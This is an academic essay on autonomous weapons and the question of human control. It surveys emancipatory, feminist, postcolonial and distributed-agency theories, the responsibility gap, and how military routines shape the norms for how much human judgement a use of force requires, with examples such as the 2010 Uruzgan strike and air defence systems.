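Both of the views Wyn Jones criticised survive in the debate on autonomous weapons. Williams (2021), in *Locating LAWS*, quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat who chaired the UN expert group, as writing that the forces bringing AI into security work are "simply too powerful to be rolled back". Wyn Jones would have asked who those forces are. A loitering munition can be designed to finish its dive or to crash harmlessly in a field when it loses its radio link. People chose between these designs and funded the choice, and others could have argued against it.

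They would have had to argue early. David Collingridge observed in 1980 that nobody can foresee the need to change a technology while it is still easy to change, and that change is slow and expensive by the time the need is obvious. *The 'Killer Robot' Debate and Human Emancipation* (Kaklauskaite, 2017), a master's thesis at Central European University, presents Wyn Jones's approach as a promising way to address this difficulty, because it exposes the assumptions behind a design to criticism. That seems optimistic for weapons, which armed forces usually develop in secret.

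Booth's remark about governments has an implication for autonomous weapons that neither he nor Wyn Jones was in a position to develop. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers willing to do it, and soldiers have sometimes refused. Technology has been reducing the number of people who could refuse. Kaklauskaite cites an estimate that the United States needed 1,000 bombers and 10,000 men to destroy one ground target in the Second World War, whereas in Iraq and Afghanistan one pilot with one remotely controlled aircraft could destroy six. Most of those 10,000 men had very little influence over decisions. Still, a government with autonomous weapons might need the consent of only a commander and a few technicians, which could matter more to its own population than the weapons' accuracy.

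Kaklauskaite considers Wyn Jones's account inadequate for this kind of warfare. He accepted that technology and society shape each other but treated them as separate realities, one material and one social. She argues that soldiers now rely on machines so heavily that this separation no longer holds, and draws on the feminist scholar Cristina Masters, who studied how the American military describes its "cyborg soldier". Masters found that the military now ascribed to equipment the qualities it had once prized in men, such as reason and physical prowess, and described the soldier's own body as a weak point for engineers to fix. The equipment liberates soldiers by taking them off the battlefield, but it also separates them from the people they kill, whom they see as marks on a screen.

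This moves too quickly from how an army writes about machines to who has agency. A document that praises a drone's judgement is evidence of what its authors admire. The engineer who set the drone's alert threshold still made a choice, and Wyn Jones's old-fashioned question about who chose what helps us understand her role better than the figure of the cyborg does. Kaklauskaite's demand that emancipatory scholars pay attention to bodies is more useful, because those scholars had written a great deal about freeing people and much less about how a weapon's operator sees those people.

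*Security after emancipation* (Peoples, 2010) identifies a different gap in the Welsh School, which wants to transform world politics but says comparatively little about violence and resistance. Suppose villagers under a brutal occupation buy cheap munitions that pick out armoured vehicles by themselves and might help to free them. Booth insisted that nobody's emancipation should come at the expense of others, which is hard to reconcile with killing the vehicles' crews. But a theory that condemned the villagers on those grounds would leave them under occupation. A theory of emancipation should address this case, because the villagers are acting to remove a constraint.

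### How targeting sorts bodies

In 2010 American forces killed 23 people in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. A drone crew in Nevada had followed a small convoy for hours, debating whether the passengers were women, children or "military-aged males", and at one point took their praying as a sign that they were Taliban. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, which were carrying civilians. Lauren Wilcox, a feminist scholar of war, builds *Embodying algorithmic war* around this attack. She calls drone warfare "embodied and embodying" because people with bodies and feelings carry it out, and their screens, categories and data turn the people below into particular kinds of bodies, such as the dangerous adult male. Wilcox rejects the hope that algorithms will remove such prejudices, and argues that algorithmic war puts gender "into the service of the violence it enables".

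Sex can help predict who is a fighter and still be a misleading way to sort people. In a hypothetical district of 20,000 adults, half of them men, with 200 fighters, all men, an adult chosen at random has a 1 per cent chance of being a fighter, and a man has a 2 per cent chance. Software that looks for useful signals would pick up this doubling, but 98 of every 100 men are still civilians. An analyst who has spent all day looking at "military-aged males" could easily forget that. The same habit of sorting by sex makes "women and children" stand for civilians in general, so civilian men get less protection than the law requires and observers may overlook women who fight.

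Uruzgan is imperfect evidence about software because people did the sorting there. Software could learn their categories from the people who label its training images, but it could also use patterns that have no name. PRIO's *Book Review* of *On Posthuman War* contrasts Wilcox's position with the book's claim that computation in war mixes data and matter in ways that categories like race and gender cannot fully explain. A program might flag someone for a combination of journeys, phone calls and waking hours without any data on sex. It could still flag far more innocent men than innocent women, since men and women in many places travel and telephone differently, so the two positions are less opposed than they look. Comparing the program's error rates by sex and age would show whether it did. Armed forces have, or could collect, the data for that comparison.

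Governments have argued about this too. Araújo de Lima's master's thesis at Aalborg University, *Narratives of Security and Ethics in Humanitarian Arms Control* (2022), compares the Palestinian and Israeli contributions to the UN expert group in 2021. Palestine's delegates linked a person's security to gender and ethnicity, while Israel's spoke of individuals without reference to either and, in Araújo de Lima's reading, treated their needs as part of the state's. She argues that Israel could present autonomous weapons as ethical partly because it treated arms control as a public realm of hard military matters, where concern for the lives of particular people had no place. She chose the two delegations for their contrast, so her study does not show how common either position is.

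### The human in "human control"

Most participants in these talks want people to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, meaning control that is real and not merely formal. Feminist writers ask what sort of person these participants imagine exercising it. Williams draws on Heather Roff, who noticed that supporters of autonomous weapons praise them as rational, detached and logical, qualities that Western culture has long associated with men, and contrast them with emotional and impulsive human beings. Even the toughest male officer fails by that standard, and in Roff's words, "all humans become subordinated as weak, incapable and emotional". An advocate of human control who answers that a well-trained officer is also calm and logical has accepted a standard by which the officer will compare badly with the weapon.

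Feminists can agree that calm is good in anyone about to fire a missile and still point out that fear, pity and doubt sometimes carry information, as when an analyst feels uneasy because two of the figures on her screen look short enough to be children. Drone operators also seem less detached than Masters's account suggests. *Grim reapers*, which uses interviews with former British crews of the Reaper drone, describes their experience of lethal operations through the idea of haunting, in which the dead remain present. Wilcox, in *Drones, Swarms, and Becoming-Insect*, suggests that the robot as a substitute for the ideal male warrior may be going out of date as armed forces turn to swarms modelled on insects. She expects these swarms to become "technologies of racialisation", which would change the stereotype without removing it.

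Williams extends the criticism from gender to the whole Western idea of a person. He first argues that nobody can say what makes control meaningful without some idea of what a human being is and what the control is for, so the question of the "meaningful human" logically comes before the question of meaningful control. Participants in the debate generally assume that "human" is neutral and skip the first question.

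Williams then examines what three bodies of writing assume about the person who should control these weapons. In security studies, this person is an astute strategist and skilled diplomat who knows military doctrine and calculates calmly under pressure. Lawyers and ethicists imagine an individual with rights who acts consciously and can answer for it afterwards. Engineers appeal to what reasonable people would accept, and some compare autonomous weapons with driver-assistance systems in cars, which ignores the moral difference between peace and war. Researchers who have sought the public's views have mostly asked Americans. Williams concludes that all three groups have the same person in mind, a Western, white man who is rational and self-contained.

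Williams argues that this figure owes its authority to a selective history. Strategists treat the Cold War as a success for careful management by great powers, and forget the millions who died in its proxy wars and the colonial wars before it. Every US National Security Strategy from 2002 to 2017 described badly governed places as a source of danger. People who live in such places therefore enter the discussion as part of a threat or as potential casualties, and hardly ever as people who know something about weapons. Williams says participants in the debate see them as "meaningless humans". They have more experience of armed drones than anyone else, yet they have no say over where autonomous weapons will operate or how anyone will answer for mistakes.

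Williams draws his alternative from traditions in which a person exists through relationships. He names Daoism, Confucianism, Advaita philosophy from India and the indigenous cultures of the Andes. Someone who holds such a view would ask how a weapon changes the ties between those who use it, those who live under it and the land they live on, and would see little sense in looking for control inside one officer's head. Williams proposes research led by the affected communities and a more honest history of Western warfare. He takes no position on whether the weapons or the rules for them are neocolonial, which he considers a separate question.

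The first step of this argument is sound, and the description of the literature is mostly persuasive. The argument is weaker on governments outside the West. The Non-Aligned Movement, Sri Lanka, Brazil, Cuba and South Africa have all based arguments at the UN on the law of war, in much the same terms as European campaigners. Williams takes this as a sign of how narrow the debate is. But a Sri Lankan diplomat who invokes that law may mean what she says, and explaining away her choice of argument denies her the agency that the theory is meant to recognise. Williams could answer that diplomats do not speak for villagers, but this is true in every country.

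He also overstates how foreign relational thinking is to the West, since Booth treats the individual as a social being and feminist ethics of care begins from relationships. Relational thinking also does not always favour strangers. A Confucian who owes most to his own family and ruler might care less about a distant village than a European lawyer who believes in universal rights would.

### What people under drones do

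Williams found no interest in how people who had lived under drones thought about human control, but researchers have at least recorded what some of them did. For *Living Under Drones* (2012), law clinics at Stanford and New York University interviewed more than 130 people, including 69 from North Waziristan in Pakistan who had witnessed strikes or surveillance, survived a strike or lost relatives. Some avoided meeting in groups, even for the jirga, the assembly that settles local disputes, because a gathering might attract attention from the air. Some parents kept their children home from school. People also hesitated to help the wounded because second strikes had killed rescuers.

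The interviewers worked in Pakistani cities because they could not work safely in Waziristan. A legal charity that represented victims helped find many of the interviewees. The study shows that these things happened, but not how common they were. Williams mentions methodological shortcomings in such research, and adds that researchers tend to force people's experiences into legal categories before counting them as meaningful.

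Staying away from the jirga is a choice, though Booth would hardly call it a free one. It may also affect targeting, because if enough families stop gathering, the few that still do will look more unusual to an analyst or a program searching for odd behaviour. People who adapt to surveillance change the data it collects, usually without knowing how that data will be interpreted.

Some of the people targeted know how they are tracked. American forces often found their targets by locating a phone, and a former drone operator told The Intercept in 2014 that some Taliban leaders used as many as 16 SIM cards. At meetings, he said, fighters mixed their cards in a bag and each left with a different one. This was a clever defence against phone tracking, but it endangered whoever left with a targeted person's card.

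*Digitising the virtual* (2020) argues that the violence of armed drones lies in how they cripple people's capacity to respond to their surroundings. This describes the empty jirga but not the bag of SIM cards. In *Security (studies) and the limits of critique*, Coleman and Rosenow warn their fellow critics against this sort of overstatement. They argue that scholars who study security as a form of power too quickly treat its logic as determining everything, and would do better to begin with people's struggles against it.

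Recent evidence from Ukraine also suggests that human control does not by itself protect civilians. For *Hunted From Above* (2025), a report on Russian drone attacks on civilians in the city of Kherson, Human Rights Watch interviewed 36 survivors and witnesses. The drone operators had ample control over the attacks, since they could see the people they were attacking and chose to attack them. Residents have learned to go out in rain or fog, when small drones fly badly, and the city has hung nets over some streets.

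*Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026) treats Israel's targeting software as a system that classifies people and makes violence against them look legitimate. Radeljić divides responsibility among states, the engineers and contractors who turn data into weapons, and individuals who take part in such systems or resist them. He argues that the experience of those most affected should guide the ethics of AI. The paper is an argument about responsibility, not a field study, but it allows for people who resist, whom accounts of all-powerful software tend to leave out.

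### The officer with four minutes

The main objection to these views is that their proponents criticise well but do not specify who must decide what. An officer might have four minutes to decide whether to approve a strike on a house. Software rates the man inside as a likely commander, and a drone has watched five other people go in. Booth would have her free people from what constrains them, but the man may be terrorising the district and the five visitors may be his children. Wilcox would tell her to distrust the label "military-aged male", and Williams would ask whose idea of humanity her orders assume. She could agree with all three and still not know whether to approve the strike.

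The best reply builds on Bode's point that a focus on the last human in the loop hides earlier decisions, including, in this case, the decision that four minutes is enough. Emancipatory, feminist and postcolonial arguments can be a basis for duties on the people who make those decisions. Engineers could be required to report error rates by sex and age. Commanders could forbid analysts to treat being an adult man as evidence of being a fighter. Investigators could be required to take testimony from residents before closing a case. Terrenas accepts that the theory of emancipation has gaps and proposes to repair it partly with ethnography, including a collaborative kind in which researchers treat the people they study as consultants. Armed forces could use such work to learn what an ordinary gathering looks like before their software flags one.

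None of this gives the enemy a veto. Williams says explicitly that he does not want to transfer control to others, and residents could help set the standards for a weapon without approving individual attacks. The reply is convincing for setting aims, finding and checking targets, and reviewing what happened, but it helps much less with the decision to attack.

The people affected may also disagree with one another. For a study published in 2018, the political scientist Aqil Shah interviewed 167 adults from North Waziristan and found that many supported the American strikes, though others in the district had stopped going to funerals because they feared the strikes. A resident robbed by the commander may want the house destroyed, while the family next door wants it left alone. The officer has to choose between them, and these theories give her no rule for choosing.

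## The view that agency is shared between people and machines

The officer has four minutes to decide whether to approve the strike. She knows the man in the house mainly as a score, and his five visitors as shapes on a drone's video feed. Scholars influenced by the sociology of science think that the score, the camera, the time limit and her training all help to produce her decision, and that none of them could produce it alone. They describe this as distributed agency, which arises from the interaction of people and machines and belongs to neither alone. If she approves the strike, they think it leaves out too much to say that she killed six people, or that the software did and she let it. These scholars mostly mean agency in the causal sense, but some also apply the idea to choice, which is the source of much of the dispute about responsibility.

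### Actants and cuts

Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and other sociologists developed actor-network theory in the 1980s by following scientists and engineers at work. One of Latour's examples was a hotel manager whose guests kept leaving with their room keys. A polite sign had little effect, but attaching a heavy weight to each key worked, because nobody wanted to carry it around. In this theory, the manager, the sign and the weight are all "actants". Bode adopts a definition of an actant as "whoever or whatever takes part in the process", so the weight can be one without having intentions.

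Leese and Hoijtink (2019), in *How (not) to talk about technology*, apply this thinking to international relations. They argue that "agency does not precede action, but action constitutes agency", which reverses the usual order of explanation. A researcher therefore starts with something that happened and traces what made it possible, without deciding beforehand who or what can act. They accept that this rules out a general theory, since who or what has agency will differ from case to case.

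They borrow an example from the political theorist Jane Bennett, who wrote about the blackout that hit some 50 million people in the United States and Canada in August 2003. Several generators in Ohio and Michigan dropped out, which changed the flow of current. A brush fire burnt one transmission line, other lines touched trees, and one power plant after another disconnected itself. The example illustrates well how things can combine to do what nobody intended. But the official investigation also found that a utility, FirstEnergy, had failed to trim the trees under its lines, which was its responsibility.

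Karen Barad, a feminist philosopher who trained as a physicist, goes further and describes agency as "not an attribute but the ongoing reconfigurings of the world", a sentence the anthropologist Lucy Suchman takes as her motto in *Agencies in Technology Design*. Barad prefers the word "intra-action" to "interaction", which suggests that two finished things meet and affect each other. According to the reference site Critical Posthumanism, "intra-action" means that things come into being through their relationship. In Suchman's reading, separate entities result from "cuts" in relations, and people help make those cuts.

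The view that agency is shared between people and machines is hard to assess as a claim about all matter, but it fits military work well. An air force divides a single activity when it gives one person the controls, another the camera, and a third, in a different state, the job of interpreting the pictures. An investigator who later writes "operator error" divides the activity again by singling out the operator's part in it.

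Weber and Suchman (2016), in *Human–machine autonomies*, use these ideas to argue against the automation of weapons. They turn to the history of engineering to explain how people came to treat the human and the machine as separate. Cybernetics, which grew partly out of wartime research on aiming anti-aircraft guns, described both people and machines as systems that correct themselves through feedback. Later roboticists built machines that reacted to their surroundings without a central plan. Both traditions undermined the idea of a self-contained individual who thinks first and then acts. Weber and Suchman argue that engineers nevertheless returned to that idea when they designed "autonomous" machines. They see it in the Pentagon's roadmap for unmanned systems from 2013 to 2038, which describes future systems "able to make decisions and react without human interaction".

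Two examples in Geographical Imaginations' *Crossing the line*, a blog post about their essay, show why it matters where people draw the line between human and machine agency. In a test off California, pilots directed an anti-ship missile for the first half of its flight. It then broke off contact with them and picked one of three ships to strike. The Pentagon called the missile semi-autonomous, which made the machine's part in the attack look small and kept the missile out of a more tightly regulated category. In 2014 Itzhar Jona, of Israel Aerospace Industries, made the machine's part look large as a selling point. He described a loitering munition as a drone that "thinks and decides for itself", and said its operator would not have to deal with "all sorts of dilemmas".

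Security scholars often call such work posthumanist. Schwarz (2017), in *Hybridity and Humility*, uses Audra Mitchell's definition of "posthuman security" as an umbrella term for approaches that do not put humans at the centre and that include machines, ecosystems, networks and animals among the things that shape security. This differs from transhumanism, the project of improving people through technology. Schwarz is uneasy about the label because security and ethics are human concepts and may have nothing to refer to if humans are left out. Ecosystems and animals matter little to an account of how an officer chooses a target. The useful part of the approach is the requirement to examine how equipment and procedures have shaped what she notices before asking what she decided.

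### What drone crews saw and did

These scholars found plenty to study in drone crews, because an air force divides the work of a single attack among people in several rooms, often on different continents, and transcripts of some of their conversations survive.

Screens were commonly thought to detach people from killing. *Drone Personnel* (2017) collects examples of this view, including P. W. Singer's claim that signals and cables connect drone teams to the battlefield, but not "emotionally or psychologically", and many comparisons with video games. Caroline Holmqvist's *Undoing war* questions the claim that robots take the human experience out of war. She proposes studying the people and the equipment as one complex whole of "fleshy and steely bodies". She asks how the experience of war changes, whereas those who compare it to a video game assume that the experience disappears.

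The geographer Derek Gregory (2012), in *Moving targets and violent geographies*, places drones in a long history of killing at a distance. He quotes an old forecast that aircraft would gain enough range for air forces to fight from home, without bomber stations like those in Britain. In *From a View to a Kill* (2011), he argued that drone crews feel close to the war, and some put the distance at eighteen inches, from the eye to the screen. But they feel closer to the soldiers they are protecting than to the people they may kill, because they talk with the soldiers all day by radio and typed message and only watch the others.

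The 2010 attack in Uruzgan, which Wilcox also studied, shows how people and machines can share agency. Analysts in Florida watched the same video as the crew in Nevada and reported at least one child near the vehicles. The crew doubted it aloud. By the time the description reached the commander of the American troops on the ground, the children were being described as adolescents. The camera showed grainy figures, the chat system reduced them to a few typed words, and the crew's loyalty to the soldiers made them more inclined to see a threat.

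Peter Asaro's 2013 article on the labour of drone operators drew on an Air Force analysis that broke the job into its component tasks and on medical studies of the operators' stress. Asaro called the work "bureaucratized killing" because killing had become one task among many in a working day of watching, reporting and filling gaps on the roster. An operator whose superiors judge her by how well she follows the steps may focus more on the steps than on their consequences.

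These studies are better at showing how a decision came about than at showing what would have changed it. Nobody can rerun the Uruzgan attack with a sharper camera, or with a crew that had not been talking to the soldiers. The analysts in Florida had the same pictures as the crew and saw a child, which is evidence that the technology did not determine what people saw. The analysts differed from the crew in their job and in whom they were talking to. Equipment and procedure made one mistake easy, but some people still avoided it.

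Shared agency also does not necessarily lighten the burden on the people involved. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article on teams of soldiers and machines, considers how people who become "enmeshed" with autonomous systems may suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong.

### Bode's spectrum

Bode put this theory into a form that a defence ministry could use. In her 2025 policy brief, she argues that working with software gives people "affordances", or possibilities for action that they would otherwise lack, such as searching enormous quantities of data for patterns. It also limits them, because the results lack the context that usually makes human behaviour intelligible. For example, a program may help an analyst find, among a million people, a man who visits a warehouse every night, but have no record that he is its watchman.

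Bode pictures distributed agency as a line with human agency at one end and machine agency at the other. She places practices along it, meaning the patterned, routine ways in which people work with a system. Some practices leave more room for human judgement than others. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, the US military university's research institute, uses a more familiar kind of scale. It sorts systems into levels of autonomy, beginning with "assistive" and "advisory" software, and gives the human role at each level. Two teams that use identical software can fall at different points on Bode's line. If one team studies the images first and then compares its conclusions with the program's, while the other starts from the program's list and opens an image only when something looks odd, the second team belongs nearer the machine end.

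Practices move along the line for reasons that Bode describes as often mundane. People tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, especially under stress. Sensors collect more data than analysts can read, so armed forces add software to process it, which further widens the gap between what people and machines can analyse. Commanders who hope to fight "at machine speed" come to see human deliberation as a delay. These pressures all move practices towards the machine end, even if no one decides that they should.

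Bode adds that military decisions involve many people and systems at once, and that one system's output often serves as another's data. Small shifts in agency from people to machines can then add up. In a hypothetical case, three teams handle every suggested target in turn, and each looks closely at half of them, chosen independently. One target in eight then reaches the commander without a close look from anyone. If a heavier workload cuts each team's share to a fifth, the proportion rises to just over half, though each team could still truthfully say that it checks the machine's suggestions.

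Bode suggests that armed forces map their practices on the line, watch which way those practices are moving, and then decide where they object. She thinks a larger role for the machine may be less troubling in data processing than in nominating targets. This is sensible, though the two tasks can be hard to separate. Software that discards 99 per cent of the video as uninteresting has already ruled out most possible targets and removed any evidence in that video that the remaining ones are harmless.

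In her brief, Bode also rejects an approach that system engineers have used since at least the 1970s, which is to list what people and machines each do better and divide the work accordingly. Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted this principle for human-machine teams in 2018, and RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* reports that people still generally regard human and machine thinking as complementary. People who divide work this way assume that strengths and weaknesses are fixed, so that giving a task to a machine removes a human weakness and changes nothing else. Bode points to research showing that the transfer creates new weaknesses. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the classic one in 1983: automation leaves people to monitor a process, which they do badly, and to take over in an emergency, using skills they no longer practise. A list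 might also assign constant watching to the machine and an understanding of context to the analyst, even though the analyst learned much of that context by watching.

This criticism is right, though Bode does not fully avoid the habit herself. She begins her own account with "ideal-typical" differences, stating that people have common sense and that machines cannot say "I don't know". Engineers can set a program to return "unknown" when its confidence is low, so this inability is partly a design choice.

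A larger problem is that the line has machine agency at one end. Bode says it is a mistake to think of machine agency as separate from human processes, because people design the systems, label the data and refine the results. If so, a practice that moves towards "machine agency" has often moved power from one group of people to another. An analyst who stops questioning the software's alerts has ceded influence to whoever set the threshold for an alert. A single line can show that the analyst has lost influence, but not who gained it, so a ministry that used only the line might blame a machine for a contractor's decision.

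BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for AI agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Such agents, built on large language models, can direct sensors, switch between sources of data, interpret conflicting reports and decide when to ask a person for help. The paper presents the argument that these abilities make human judgement ineffectual. The ability to decide when to ask for help complicates the spectrum most. If the software decides which cases reach the analyst, she may have wide room for judgement in each case but see few of them.

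### From control to agency

Bode took the argument further in a forum by Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025), *Myth, Power, and Agency*. She objects to the word "control" because it implies that only the person influences the machine. With "agency", a researcher can also ask how the machine affects the person's judgement. She also criticises armed forces for treating human-machine interaction as a set of problems to solve, often with more technology. If operators distrust a program, for instance, the usual response is to build trust by making its workings easier to interpret. That may help, but operators who trust a program more may also check it less.

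Her most useful suggestion, which draws on work by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, is to ask what a person in the loop is there for. The person may have a corrective role (to catch the machine's mistakes), a dignitary role (to ensure that a human being has considered the person whose life is at stake) or an accountability role. An officer with a veto and a screen might fill none of these roles. Catching mistakes requires a source of information other than the software, and being accountable requires the authority to say no, the relevant information, the ability to deliberate and enough time to do it.

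*Who acts?* (2026), a paper on agency as an analytical concept, was part of a June 2026 panel on the British International Studies Association's *AI Ethics and the Military* (2026) programme. In its abstract, the paper argues that scholars have focused heavily on human control over military AI and too little on what agency means. It proposes treating agency as something that people and AI systems constitute jointly.

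Later that month, at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, Bode (2026) defined human agency as "the intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes". She used the idea to explain nominal control, in which a person formally approves an action but lacks the time, information or mental capacity to judge it. Her brief of the previous year had defined agency as a "socioculturally mediated capacity to act", along with making reasoned choices. The new definition centres on intention, which improves the account. A camera can affect an outcome but cannot intend one, so the definition allows for causes throughout the system while treating human agency as something particular people have to varying degrees. It also moves her some way from Barad, who holds that agency is not an attribute anyone has.

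Much of this remains conceptual. Bode's research project, the Center for War Studies' *HuMach. Human-Machine Interaction* (2024), aims to study distributed agency empirically, including how much room people still have to deliberate. It is due to run until 2028.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

If the officer, the score, the camera and the clock produced the strike together, it may seem that nobody has to answer for it. Courts and moral philosophers usually trace responsibility from a conscious decision, through an action, to its consequences. Leese and Hoijtink acknowledge that this is more complicated if agency doesn't require intention and free will. Bächle (2026), in *The AI-Augmented Super Soldier*, likewise finds that the reassuring language of responsibility and control often doesn't match how people and machines interact.

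In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" created by learning machines. We normally hold the maker or user of a machine responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning may come to follow rules that its makers did not write and its users cannot inspect. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame the makers or users for what it then does, and the machine itself cannot be blamed either.

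Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He held that a just war requires someone we can justly hold responsible for deaths. The programmers may not be responsible if they warned that the weapon could make choices they did not foresee. The commanding officer might be responsible for ordering its use, as with artillery that can miss, but the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less its choice of target reflects the order. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, though he was writing about machines far more independent than a radar-guided gun.

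Madeleine Clare Elish identified an opposite danger, that the blame will fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and those who built it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but its indicator light in the control room went out as if it had closed, because the light showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Blaming them was easier than seeing the part played by whoever had decided what the light should show.

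The idea of distributed agency is most useful here, because a researcher who traces everything that contributed to the accident will find the light and then its designer. But the same method makes Sparrow's worry seem more serious, because it keeps adding participants, and each new one gives the others another excuse.

### Who must answer

Weber and Suchman anticipated the objection. They want scholars to recognise both that human and machine agency are inseparable in contemporary war and that law, politics and ethics have to identify what people did and must answer for. On this view, describing how causes combine does not settle who is responsible. Critical Posthumanism likewise defends theorists who extend agency beyond humans, arguing that they do not abandon human responsibility.

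The law already holds people responsible when others contributed to the harm. An employer may have to pay for an accident that an employee caused. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent subordinates' crimes that he should have known about, even if he gave no order and was not present. If three people each knowingly supply one part of a bomb used in a murder, a court does not reduce each person's guilt because the others contributed. The cruder version of the objection, that shared causation leaves nobody responsible, is therefore wrong.

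Blame is more difficult because it depends on what a person knew and could have chosen, and theorists of distributed agency say that the system shapes both. The commander in Uruzgan thought about adolescents because that was the word passed to him. The better a researcher explains how he reached his judgement, the weaker the case for blaming him looks. That may be fair to him, but the analyst who typed the message and the engineer who designed the chat system also worked under pressure. The theory does not include a limit on such excuses, so its defenders have to bring in a principle from outside.

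Bode's forum contribution offers a good candidate for what human agency requires: authority, information, the ability to deliberate, and time. In a hypothetical case, software recommends a strike on a mountain village and a family dies. The engineer knew that the program raised many false alerts in mountains, but had no say in where the army used it. The commander had the authority to refuse but never saw the false-alert figure. The operator had ten seconds to decide. A military lawyer had weeks, but spent them on the general rules for using the program and never heard of this target. Nobody met all four conditions, although the organisation as a whole had everything it needed to avoid the mistake.

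Better records would not solve this by themselves. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) warns against confusing traceability with accountability, and even a perfect log of the village strike would list four contributions without identifying who should have brought them together. An army has to assign that duty in advance. Before buying a technology, it could ask, as Holland Michel (2024) proposes in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, whether using it would increase or reduce the degree to which anyone in the organisation can be held accountable. An officer who neglects the job of getting the false-alert figure to commanders can be blamed, but if nobody has that job, the blame moves to those who put the program into service without creating the job.

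This also answers much of Matthias's argument. An engineer may be unable to predict which lorry a learning system will mistake for a launcher and still know that it will mistake some. People can be held responsible for taking a known risk, or for not trying to find out how large it was. Sparrow's point about fairness still applies to a junior commander whose superiors ordered her to use the weapon, but not to the ministry that chose it. A responsibility gap remains when everyone took proper care in testing the system, giving warnings and deploying it, and it still killed the wrong people. The state can still owe the victims' families an explanation and compensation, but it may be that nobody deserves punishment, as already happens after some accidents in war that don't involve AI.

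Hälterlein and Weber, in *"Meaningful Human Control" and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, are more pessimistic. They examined a screenshot from the "Ethical AI Demonstrator" for the Future Combat Air System, a European project, and found that it was hard to trace how the system reached its results and that users would be inclined to accept its recommendations. They conclude that neither effective human control nor attribution of responsibility looks feasible unless armed forces give up the speed that automation offers. If they are right, governments that insist on this speed are also choosing to deprive operators of the chance to judge, and can be held responsible for that choice even when no operator can fairly be held responsible for a particular strike.

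## The view that military routines decide what human judgement means

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, whose work Çakır wanted Human Security to borrow, argue that military habits settle how much human judgement a use of force requires, often before any diplomat has raised the question. These habits form gradually, and governments rarely make a single decision to fight faster than their officers can think. For example, a navy buys a gun that can stop incoming missiles, crews find it works best in automatic mode, and instructors teach the next crews to leave it there. After some years, everyone aboard regards this as the normal way to defend a ship.

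### Standards that nobody negotiated

A norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour. In the usual account, which the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out in 1998, norms begin when campaigners persuade some governments that, for example, landmines are unacceptable. Once enough governments agree, others join them, and the standard may become a treaty that armies apply. Later scholars, notably Antje Wiener, also saw norms as made by talking, but pointed out that governments go on arguing about what a norm means after they have accepted it.

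Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argue that people also make norms by doing things repeatedly. They define norms broadly, as "standards of appropriateness for specific practices", and include two kinds. Fundamental norms, such as human rights, concern right and wrong. Procedural norms concern what an organisation considers proper and effective, such as efficiency, discipline and obedience to orders. In Wiener's scheme, standard procedures come at the end of the process, when officials carry out principles that others have debated. Bode and Huelss think procedures can instead give principles their content. Hardly anyone contests procedures on ethical grounds, so this can happen unnoticed.

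Suppose a future treaty requires a person to make a "considered decision" before each attack but does not say how long the decision must take. If crews in forty navies already take eight seconds, and their manuals describe this as sound practice, government lawyers will probably conclude that eight seconds is enough. A diplomat who proposed a minimum of three minutes would be implying that those navies had acted wrongly for years.

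Bode and Huelss's main precedent is the American use of drones to kill suspected terrorists abroad under contested readings of international law. These strikes created a status quo that other governments could copy and that critics found hard to reverse, but not customary law, which requires a general practice that states accept as legally binding. In a 2013 poll, 75 per cent of American voters approved of the strikes. In a shorter essay, Bode and Huelss (2017) mention an older example, unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War, which undermined rules that states had agreed.

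Governments do sometimes regulate a weapon before it is used. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss (2022) compare blinding lasers, which states banned before they were fully operational, with submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons, which states regulated only after using them. The usual account fits the lasers well. Bode and Huelss argue that autonomous weapons are following a different path, which they call "silent norm-making". One reason is that autonomy is a feature rather than a type of weapon. Engineers can add it gradually to a gun, a boat or a missile, so no single addition seems an obvious occasion for international talks.

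The 2018 article lists several pressures towards more autonomy. Machines process more data than people can, the radio link to a distant operator slows a weapon down and can be jammed, and each armed force fears falling behind its rivals. But Bode and Huelss also found procedural norms that work against autonomy. Armed forces are organised around control, and officers dislike giving it up. The US military has cancelled several expensive programmes, and one analyst detected "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". The theory therefore does not establish whether an army's routines will favour autonomy or limit it, which requires evidence from weapons that crews have operated for a long time.

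### Twenty-eight air defence systems and five failures

This evidence comes from air defence. At least 89 states have systems that detect, track and can shoot down aircraft or missiles, and some of these systems have worked automatically for decades. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons have mostly ignored these systems because they assume that crews keep them under strict control. Bode and Watts (2021) tested that assumption in *Meaning-less Human Control*. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 systems from around the world in a separate publication, then examined how people and machines interacted in four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft.

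Their history begins with gunners who followed enemy planes by hand. The US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight of the Second World War corrected the gunner's aim for the target's movement, but he still chose the target and kept it in his sights. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles then left crews less time to react. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with missiles in 1967, the US Navy developed the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot at missiles by itself. By 2017 its makers had produced more than 850 for over twenty states.

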